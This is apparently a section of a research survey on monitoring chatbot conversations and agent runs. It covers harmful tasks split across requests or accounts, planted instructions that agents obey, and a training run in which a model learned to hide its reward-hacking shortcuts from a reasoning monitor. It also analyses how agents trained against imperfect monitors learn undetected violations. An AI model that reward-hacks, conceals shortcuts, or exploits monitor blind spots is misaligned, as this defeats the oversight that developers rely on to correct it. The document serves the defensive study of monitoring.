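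Suppose the man with the boat problem announces his plan in his first message, chats about other things, and asks in his fifth message when it gets dark. A monitor that reads only the latest exchange misses the plan, and one that scores the whole conversation after it ends detects the plan too late to stop the answer. The timing also depends on what the monitor is checking for. If it checks whether the user wants to do harm, it should flag the conversation from the first message, whatever the chatbot replies, but if it checks whether the chatbot is helping with something harmful, it should flag the conversation only when the chatbot writes "About 7:40".

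A monitor that sees more of a conversation or agent run usually needs more compute. If an agent run has 30 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 6,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything so far at each new message processes 200 · (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 93,000 tokens. It can avoid much of this extra processing by scoring only the agent's messages, or by saving and reusing its earlier computation, as Anthropic's classifier does.

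*Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen et al., 2025) proposed a sequential monitor for harmful tasks split into requests that look harmless one at a time. Whenever a new request arrives, the monitor rereads the growing record and judges whether all the requests so far add up to a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues report that the 2025 paper found such monitors work well even on cheap models, but that mixing in unrelated harmless requests makes the goal harder to recognize.

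### Divided requests and planted instructions

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of agent runs. Part of their benchmark comes from the 2025 paper's dataset, with 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests. In DecompBench, the agents had no memory of a task's other requests, but here all the requests arrive in one conversation, so a monitor can read them together. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, played the agent and also simulated the results of its tool calls.

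Another 2,828 runs involve prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email. The 1,881 runs in which the agent obeys the instruction count as harmful. In the other 947, it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

The table gives results for five monitors, all running on Gemma 4. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs.

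| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, divided requests | Recall, divided requests (%) | AUC, planted instructions | Recall, planted instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4 | 0.921 | 81.5 |
| Full history, judging the combined intent | 0.960 | 95.6 | 0.521 | None |
| Full history, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3 | 0.985 | 99.7 |
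| Quotes that a first model picks from the history | 0.953 | 93.2 | 0.990 | 99.5 |
| User and tool messages, with a prompt from the 2025 paper | 0.945 | 94.4 | 0.511 | None |

"None" means that no threshold kept false positives within 10%.

On divided requests, reading the full history cut the share of harmful runs that the monitor missed from 21.6% to 4.4%. It is more surprising that the monitor reading one message at a time missed so few. The requests in this benchmark may look harmless alone, but the agent's actions often don't. In one run, long before reaching the user's final goal, the agent sends company employees an email that tricks them into revealing their passwords. Gemma 4 also had access to the final goal when it wrote the agent's messages, which could have made them more revealing than a real agent's. The benchmark is therefore easier than one that meets the strict definition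 of a decomposed request, under which no single answer is harmful.

The monitor that judged the combined intent performed close to chance on planted instructions. All 2,828 runs contain a malicious instruction, so checking for malicious intent anywhere in the record can't separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones. Even at its strictest threshold, this monitor flagged 63% of the harmless runs. It fails because the contexts are alike and only the agent's response differs, whereas an output-only classifier fails when the same output appears in different contexts.

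The third monitor in the table reads the same history, but it scores only the agent's messages and judges what the agent is doing. With that change, the AUC on planted instructions rose from 0.521 to 0.985, while the AUC on divided requests fell by only 0.008. This is good evidence that what a monitor is asked to judge can matter more than how much context it reads.

The claim that sequential monitors can be lightweight holds better for divided requests than for planted instructions. On divided requests, both full-history monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even on a model with 2 billion parameters. On planted instructions, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 on a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 on the 2-billion-parameter one.

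A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for blocking, because if one run in a thousand were harmful, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The field of AI control treats the agent itself as a possible adversary, and Pramod and colleagues note that an influential study in that field let reviewers check only 2% of runs. A monitor that needs a 10% false-positive rate could still be the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's.

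### Flagging at the right time

Recall counts a harmful run as caught if the monitor flags it at any point, even after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag falls inside the "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the final goal.

In the run with the deceptive email, the agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen financial data to the user's contact at message 68. The window for a timely flag therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 counts as early because an unsent draft has harmed no one, and one at message 71 is late because the agent has already sent the data. Most windows are shorter, with a median of 10 messages for divided requests and 2 for planted instructions.

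By this measure, the monitors did much worse on divided requests. The first flag fell inside the window in 17% of harmful runs for the monitor that judged combined intent, 43% for the one that judged the agent's actions, and 50% for the best monitor, which read selected quotes. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same runs they used to score it. When they set the thresholds on separate runs, the rates fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

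Nearly all of the mistimed flags were early. Some were early only because the monitor that judged combined intent scored every message, so it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. After correcting for this, Pramod and colleagues found that that monitor did about as well as the one that judged actions. When they allowed flags up to four messages early, the rates for five monitors rose by 14 to 27 points.

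A flag one message before the agent does something harmful is arguably ideal, so the measure seems too strict in that case. The objection to early flags is stronger when they come during preparation, such as looking up a company's staff website, because many harmless users do the same. The researchers read 21 early flags and found that they were often on preparatory steps. In one case, nothing harmful had happened or been requested. The false-positive rate should reflect the downside of such flags, but only if the harmless runs in the test begin much like the harmful ones.

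Some monitors are early on purpose. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, built a system called RECAST that predicts when a conversation will become unsafe. If t* is the first unsafe turn, RECAST estimates after each turn t

π_t(h) = P(t* − t = h | conversation so far)

for each number of turns h up to a limit, along with the chance that nothing unsafe will happen within that limit. To keep it from reacting to sensitive topics alone, the researchers trained it partly on harmless conversations that they had made by rewriting the dangerous turns of harmful ones. RECAST predicted 88.3% of unsafe turns, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%.

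Most of those successes would not count under the harm-window measure. The better standard depends on what happens after the monitor flags a conversation. Blocking on a forecast would stop about one in eight harmless conversations. But a forecast could reasonably trigger a question from the chatbot or a review by a slower, more accurate monitor.

### Runs in which the agent refuses

A monitor should also recognize when the agent has handled a harmful request well. To test this, Pramod and colleagues made three shortened versions of each of 548 harmful runs, ending with the agent refusing at the first harmful step, at the last one, or at a point between them.

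The monitors that judged the agent's actions usually gave higher scores to runs where it complied than to runs where it refused at the first harmful step, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91. But on most of the models tested, they still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs where it refused. The monitor that judged combined intent gave the refusal message itself an average score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on every model except the smallest.

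These flags make some sense for finding users who ask for harmful things, because the request was harmful whatever the agent did. They are mistakes when used as a reason to stop the agent, because the system could interrupt a refusal, much as a careless exchange classifier could block the reply meant to stop the man from sinking the boat.

It is uncertain how large these problems are in real use. One model wrote all of the agent's refusals, and AI models also labelled where the harm began in divided requests. When two different models labelled the same 40 runs, they chose the same message in 67.5%, so some of the "early" flags may result more from the labels than from the monitors. The main tests also used fixed transcripts, so they didn't measure how a monitor would perform against someone trying to get past it.

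### Scoring conversations turn by turn

An ordinary conversation may contain no single act that marks the start of the harm. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, modelled how delusions build up over many messages, using what appear to be the same 19 people's chat logs that Moore and colleagues examined. A language model labelled about 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

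In the statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. For a chatbot's message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = a + b₁ · U + b₂ · S

U is the remaining influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and S is the remaining influence of the chatbot's own. The constant a is the baseline, and b₁ and b₂ measure how strong each influence is. A matching formula covers the user's messages. The half-life in the table is the number of turns an influence takes to fall by half.

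| Influence | Strength | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its later ones less at first, but this effect lasts much longer and accumulates. If every message endorsed a delusion, the half-lives in the table imply that the chatbot's influence on itself would build up to about 4.2 times that of a single message, and the user's influence on the chatbot to only about 1.3 times. In the actual conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09 on the log-odds scale, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message.

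Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it explained the data significantly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict the user's later ones, but they may not cause them, because an outside event or a shared topic could drive both. The labelling model also read the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional message might have made it more likely to label the next one delusional, which could inflate the short-term effects. An experiment would settle the question, but deliberately encouraging people's delusions would be unethical.

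If the estimates are roughly right, a monitor that reads only the latest exchange will put too much weight on the user's last message and miss the chatbot's earlier replies. One sensible reply might also not end a long run of delusional ones. Removing the chatbot's earlier delusional messages from its context might work better, though Mehta and colleagues didn't test this.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that evaluations in mental health should assess the whole dialogue. Suppose two chatbots both end a conversation by suggesting that the user see a doctor, but one made the suggestion at the second turn and kept to it, while the other spent eleven turns agreeing that the neighbors were spying. A test that scores only the last message gives both the same grade.

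Morrin and colleagues propose reporting when the first warning sign appears, how it develops, and whether the chatbot's attempts to help come early and continue. They describe a benchmark, Psychosis-bench, that does some of this. In its 12-turn scenarios, a judge model reads the earlier replies, scores each new one on how far it confirms a delusion and how far it enables harm, and counts offers of help. Harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so Morrin and colleagues recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations.

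Conversation length affects how well some models respond. Morrin and colleagues cite a test OpenAI published in October 2025 that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable answers as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed fairly stable. Averaging over all turns would have hidden much of that difference.

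Even a full transcript can fail to show whether the user is being harmed. People in very different mental states can write similar messages, and Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Someone may also stop sleeping or seeing friends without the chatbot writing anything unsafe. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how they slept that night.

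They also warn against ending a conversation abruptly when it becomes risky. Research on psychotherapy links imposed endings to worse outcomes, and a sudden disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt a caller's recovery. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, but it is a good reason for a monitor's flag to bring in more help instead of cutting the user off.

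In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld the conversation history from their grader. They used 18 real cases to simulate 8,640 conversations between four chatbots and users whose mental health was getting worse. The chatbots received the full conversation, while the grader, GPT-5-mini, received a description of the scenario and one turn at a time. It judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither, and rated 37% of the replies as making harm more likely.

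The researchers wanted each judgment to be independent. This helps because a grader that has just read ten terrible replies may score a decent eleventh too low, which would make it hard to tell where a conversation went wrong. But a grader without the history can't recognize that "You're right, do it tonight" approves something the user described six turns earlier, unless the scenario description mentions it. It also can't detect when a chatbot contradicts its own earlier good advice. Scoring the same replies with and without the history would show how much each problem matters and directly measure how much of the harm is relational.

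### Reasoning as part of the trajectory

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. When a chatbot tells the man with the boat problem "About 7:40", the reply doesn't show whether the chatbot noticed his plan, but the reasoning might show that it did and decided to answer anyway.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning and final answers of 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, taken from collections of harmful requests and attempts to get around safety training. Two judge models scored both texts from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on twenty safety principles. The paper calls a case a "leak" if only the reasoning scores at least 4 on some principle, and an "escape" if only the answer does.

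For all 15 models, the reasoning was more harmful than the answer on average, but the largest difference was only 0.028 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because each score is an average over twenty principles, a jump from 1 to 5 on one principle adds 0.2. A gap of 0.028 could come from one such jump in every seven prompts or from tiny differences on almost every prompt. Li and colleagues report that severe failures were rare overall and most common in a few small models.

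Whether a leak does any harm is also debatable. In one example, a model considered how someone might carry out a poisoning, then refused to help and suggested a crisis line. If nobody else reads the reasoning, the user has received a good answer. Li and colleagues are concerned about products that display the reasoning, store it or pass it to other software, because the refusal doesn't prevent the harmful reasoning from being exposed. A monitor that treats every harmful thought as a harmful act would probably flag many good refusals, as the Oxford monitors did. Escapes show that a monitor also can't assume an answer is safe because the reasoning looks harmless.

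### Training on a monitor's score

Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, although a monitor that detects bad behavior there could supply a score for a training penalty. To show why, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes.

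Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that included a penalty on the model's reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions showed 26% more of the features associated with shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

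Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase applies to their number. It would have mentioned 89 of them and left out 11. By the end it would take 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. A monitor that relied on the model's own reports would find slightly fewer shortcuts than before, so a developer watching only that monitor would conclude that the model had improved, even though the number of missed shortcuts had quadrupled.

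Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training against any imperfect monitor creates this kind of incentive. In a simplified version of the argument, let g be the extra reward that an agent expects from breaking a safety rule, p the chance that the monitor detects it, and c the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if

g > p · c

If the gain g from a violation is 0.5, the penalty c is 5 and the monitor detects 90% of violations, the expected penalty is 4.5 and the agent does better by obeying. But if the agent finds a kind of violation that the monitor detects only 5% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.25 and the agent does better by breaking the rule. Training reinforces whatever gets more reward, so it can teach the agent to find and commit violations that the monitor usually misses. The monitor's average recall then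 matters much less than its recall on the violations it detects least often.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. With a penalty of c = 100, even a 5% chance of detection would deter the violation in this example. But if the monitor had a 10% false-positive rate, harmless runs would lose 10 points on average, and the agent would learn to avoid anything that looks suspicious, including useful work.

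Baum also argues that training can favor motivated reasoning, in which a model finds excuses for breaking a rule, even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. If so, Google's policy removes the direct pressure to hide bad reasoning but leaves some indirect pressure. Baum's case rests on an analysis of incentives, and the Qwen Team's experiment with its guard model suggests that training on a safety score doesn't always backfire. The danger is greatest when an agent can gain a lot by breaking a rule and has many ways to avoid detection.

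The Oxford results suggest that a trajectory score based on combined intent would make an especially bad reward. The monitor that judged combined intent scored refusals 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion, so an agent trained to lower that score would gain little by refusing. The agent would also lose points for ordinary preparation whenever the monitor flagged a run too early. A monitor that judges the agent's actions would be a better choice if developers first reduced its false alarms on refusals.

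Developers also need an independent check from a second monitor whose scores never affect training. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update couldn't provide that check. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning suits this role well, because penalizing the reasoning taught Google's model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. If the monitor used in training flags fewer violations but the second monitor, or a human review of a sample of runs, finds as many as before, the agent has probably learned to evade the first monitor rather than follow the rules.

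## Linking separate conversations and accounts

Even a monitor that interprets a whole conversation correctly can miss harm that spans several. Suppose the man with the boat problem announces his plan on Monday, and the chatbot seems to talk him out of it. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and asks only when it gets dark. A dog walker might have the same conversation, so a monitor that reads only that conversation must give both the same score, just as an output-only classifier gives identical replies the same score. To catch the man, a monitor needs to retain information from Monday's conversation. Researchers call this kind of monitor stateful.

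In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how separating the steps of a harmful task affects whether models complete it. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, each already divided into steps, and counted a run as successful if the combined results met at least half of a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% with all the steps in one message, 26% with the steps sent one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% with each step in its own conversation. Models also refused less often as the steps were separated. Separation made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, and two tasks are too few to rank the models.

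### What a stateful monitor stores, matches and forgets

After each conversation c_t, a stateful monitor updates a record M and scores it:

M_t = update(M_{t−1}, c_t), with a flag when f(M_t) ≥ θ

The update rule determines what the monitor stores and discards. The monitor must also identify whose record to update, usually by matching conversations to an account.

Storing everything is expensive, and a model that rereads a year of conversations could easily overlook the two that matter. Keeping only the latest messages costs less, but if someone uses a chatbot all day at work, a message from Monday would be gone from the record by Thursday. Isak and Dressman compared three designs on 336 test cases.

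| What the detector keeps between conversations | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.2 | 44.6 | 61.0 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| A checklist of harmful components (Magnet) | about 95 | 75.0 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping any messages at all. The recall figures are consistent with a test of 168 attacks. If that is the right number, Magnet caught only five more than the detector that kept 20 messages, a difference that could be due to chance.

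Magnet's checklist contains the components that experts say each kind of attack needs. After every conversation, a model reads the assistant's outputs and ticks any component they supplied. The monitor flags an account when it has enough ticks for any one attack. Because ticks are permanent, harmless conversations can't push old evidence out, but a harmless user's record can only become more suspicious. A web developer might collect a login page, an email template and hosting instructions in a few years of honest work. The checklist also covers only attacks that somebody has thought of.

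Magnet reads only the assistant's side, so it is a stateful version of an output-only classifier. Isak and Dressman chose this design because people can easily disguise their intent but have more trouble hiding what the model has given them. The design works better for a decomposed request than for a completed plan. Magnet would not add a tick for "About 7:40", and it would not read the man's announcement on Monday because that isn't an output. The paper recommends tracking intent as a separate signal, which could fill this gap.

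### Judging users instead of prompts

The benchmark from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures on GPT-5 and biology questions, measures both how much a divided request helps someone and how easily a defender can detect it. The first quantity is

uplift = success rate with a strong model's help − success rate of a weak model alone

If a weak model without safeguards completes 20 of 100 harmful tasks alone and 60 with a strong model's help, the uplift is 40 percentage points. Measuring uplift requires questions that weak models can't answer and strong models refuse. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept those on which several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused, and weak models usually failed. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that an answer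 is right, so the success rates are approximate.

To measure detectability, the researchers compared prompts used to help answer a question that models refuse with prompts used to help answer one that models answer freely. They also simulated users who had already sent 10 to 400 prompts. A guard model scored each prompt, the monitor stored up to 30 of the most suspicious, and a detector evaluated them together. The table gives the AUC.

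| Detector | Single prompts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.60 | Not given |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar prompts | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The stateful detectors could recognize users whose prompts looked ordinary individually but suspicious together. The larger model gained much more from the record of prompts than the small guard did, which suggests that the detector has to work out how the prompts relate to each other. Training the small guard on similar prompts helped it more than giving it the record did.

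These gains are modest given how much more the detector reads. If a detector's errors on different prompts were independent and its scores followed bell curves of equal width, averaging four harmful prompts would raise an AUC of 0.76 to about 0.92. Either the errors tend to repeat across prompts or harmless prompts fill much of the record. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also makes frequent users look more suspicious. If 1% of harmless prompts look suspicious, someone with 400 prompts will have about four in the record, while someone with ten will usually have none. In the benchmark, false alarms rose significantly when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history.

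The comparison is in one respect harder than one using ordinary traffic, because even the harmless prompts came from a test of hazardous knowledge. A real service would have far more people asking about harmless topics such as ferns, but also far fewer harmful users.

### Linking different accounts

The benchmark assumes that each person keeps one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Its monitor scores each request and groups it with requests from any account that have similar content. When a request looks suspicious or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a second model reads the related material. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

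The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks, at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75.0%, at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. At a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

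Real services probably have a much lower share of harmful conversations, and the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The false-positive rate of 1.47% is also high for a system that refuses requests, because it would wrongly interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations.

Matching by content can also link strangers, such as thirty students with the same assignment. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that a record of requests isn't enough to tell whether separate accounts are pooling their answers, because one person with three accounts and three unconnected people can leave the same record. A company could demand proof of identity, but that would reduce privacy and exclude people who can't or won't provide it. Even perfect matching within one company would miss questions someone asked another company's model, as in the test by Jones and colleagues.

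### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that let ChatGPT take account of signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others from earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create a summary and how long it should influence replies.

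In the boat example, Monday's summary might record that the user said he would sink a neighbor's boat. If ChatGPT received that summary with Thursday's question, it could, before answering, ask whether he was still thinking about sinking the boat.

Users can't fully opt out, because turning off memory and personalization doesn't disable safety features that use limited context from earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. This kind of memory may be fairly new. *The Violation State* (2026), published four months before OpenAI announced the summaries, reports that ChatGPT still treated each new conversation the same way after more than 30 sessions with copyright violations. But the test involved copyright, a very different concern from suicide, so it may have missed other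 safeguards.

OpenAI reports how much the share of safe responses improved in its own tests. The last column of the table is calculated from those improvements.

| Test | Type of harm | Improvement | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
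| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The results across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gives no baselines, so the absolute rates are unknown. The 52% improvement on harm to others could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier rate can't have been above 66%, or 48% if OpenAI means percentage points. The model therefore failed at least a third of those tests before the update.

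OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult and decided what counted as a safe response, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The company had also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, so we can't tell how much of the improvement across conversations came from the summaries.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could conceal serious errors, because it would be about the same whether two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. A summary that mistook a novelist's plot for a plan could affect replies in conversations unrelated to the novel. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between ordinary replies with and without summaries, which is reassuring about everyday quality but provides little evidence about the few people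 whose summaries are wrong.

### Review of whole accounts

A safety summary changes what ChatGPT writes, while an account review can lead to a ban or a call to the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case to a more detailed review or ban the user. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If there is an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

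The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, mentioned earlier, revealed weaknesses in this process. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) confirms that an automated system detected the attacker's account in 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned it that June, but didn't refer it to the police because they found no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who returned, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

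The first decision was about the threshold for calling the police, and O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account under its newer criteria. The second account is a clearer example of failed matching. The letter doesn't describe what the attacker wrote there, so we can't tell whether finding it earlier would have prevented anything.

### How often harmless people would be flagged

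Linking also accumulates mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and a person has 300 of them in a year. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

About 26% of such people would have a flag on their record by the end of the year. At the 1.47% rate in the test of linked accounts, about 99% would.

A company could require more than one flag before acting. The table is based on a hypothetical million harmless users with 300 conversations each, and 100 harmful users with five relevant conversations each. The monitor has a 30% chance of flagging each relevant conversation.

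| Flags required | Harmless users reported (of 1,000,000) | Harmful users reported (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 259,000 | 83 |
| 2 | about 37,000 | 47 |
| 3 | about 3,600 | 16 |

Requiring three flags removes nearly all of the false reports, but also most of the correct ones. More than 99% of the people reported would still be harmless.

Letting flags expire also helps. If they expire at the end of each month and the person has 25 conversations a month, the chance of getting two flags in the same month at some point in the year is about 0.35%, compared with 3.7% if flags last all year. But a harmful user who triggers one flag in March and another in May would be missed.

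Errors probably aren't independent, because people return to the same subjects. Suppose all of the false flags fall on 1% of users, perhaps crime writers and emergency nurses. The average is still 0.3 flags per person per year, but each of those users gets about 30 and everyone else gets none. A monitor that treats repeated flags as stronger evidence would raise its risk estimate for the users it wrongly flags. Requiring three flags wouldn't protect them, so a reviewer needs to be able to mark a subject as harmless and have the monitor store that decision.

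### Should companies link conversations?

The case for linking rests on the severity of rare harms, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes stress that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations multiple times months before the shooting, and they want Canada to regulate consumer chatbots immediately. If a company already has warning signs, it is hard to justify discarding them whenever the user opens a new conversation. The argument is also strong for suicide, where the chatbot can respond simply by replying more kindly and carefully.

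Critics of linking worry about how else the record could be used. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that people tell chatbots about emotional distress and health problems without protection comparable to a doctor's duty of secrecy. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warns about "reverse" warrants, in which police start without a suspect and make a company search everyone's data to find, for example, anyone who typed a certain phrase. Stored safety summaries could make such a search easier, since a model would already have picked out the most alarming things people had written. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that the proposals made after Tumbler Ridge could bring private conversations with AI under state surveillance.

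EFF also expects people to hold back if they lack privacy, which could undo some of the safety benefit of linking. In an invented example, 1,000 people are in distress, and 100 of them show it only across several conversations. If linking raised the share of safe replies to those 100 from 60% to 91%, 31 more people would get a safe reply. But if 4% of the 1,000 stopped mentioning their distress, 40 people would lose the chance of a helpful reply. Even a small chilling effect could therefore outweigh a large improvement on hard cases. OpenAI's tests can't detect this effect because they use conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations, in which nobody decides to stay silent.

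The harm from a mistaken flag depends heavily on what the flag triggers. A needless question is a minor nuisance, but a needless visit from armed police could be traumatic or dangerous. Linking is much easier to defend when it only makes the chatbot more careful than when it leads to bans or police referrals. A short retention period and a way to correct false summaries would also make it easier to defend. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions, but people are unlikely to appeal against a summary they don't know about.

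Outsiders also need error rates to judge whether referrals do more good than harm. Christakis finds that the criteria, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been investigating OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge and has ordered it to produce documents. The company asked a court to review that order in October 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

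Linking would also mostly produce records about people who aren't hiding anything, which is a good reason to design the system mainly to help them. Someone who wants to hide a plan can divide it between accounts or companies, while a person in distress will probably keep using the account they already have.
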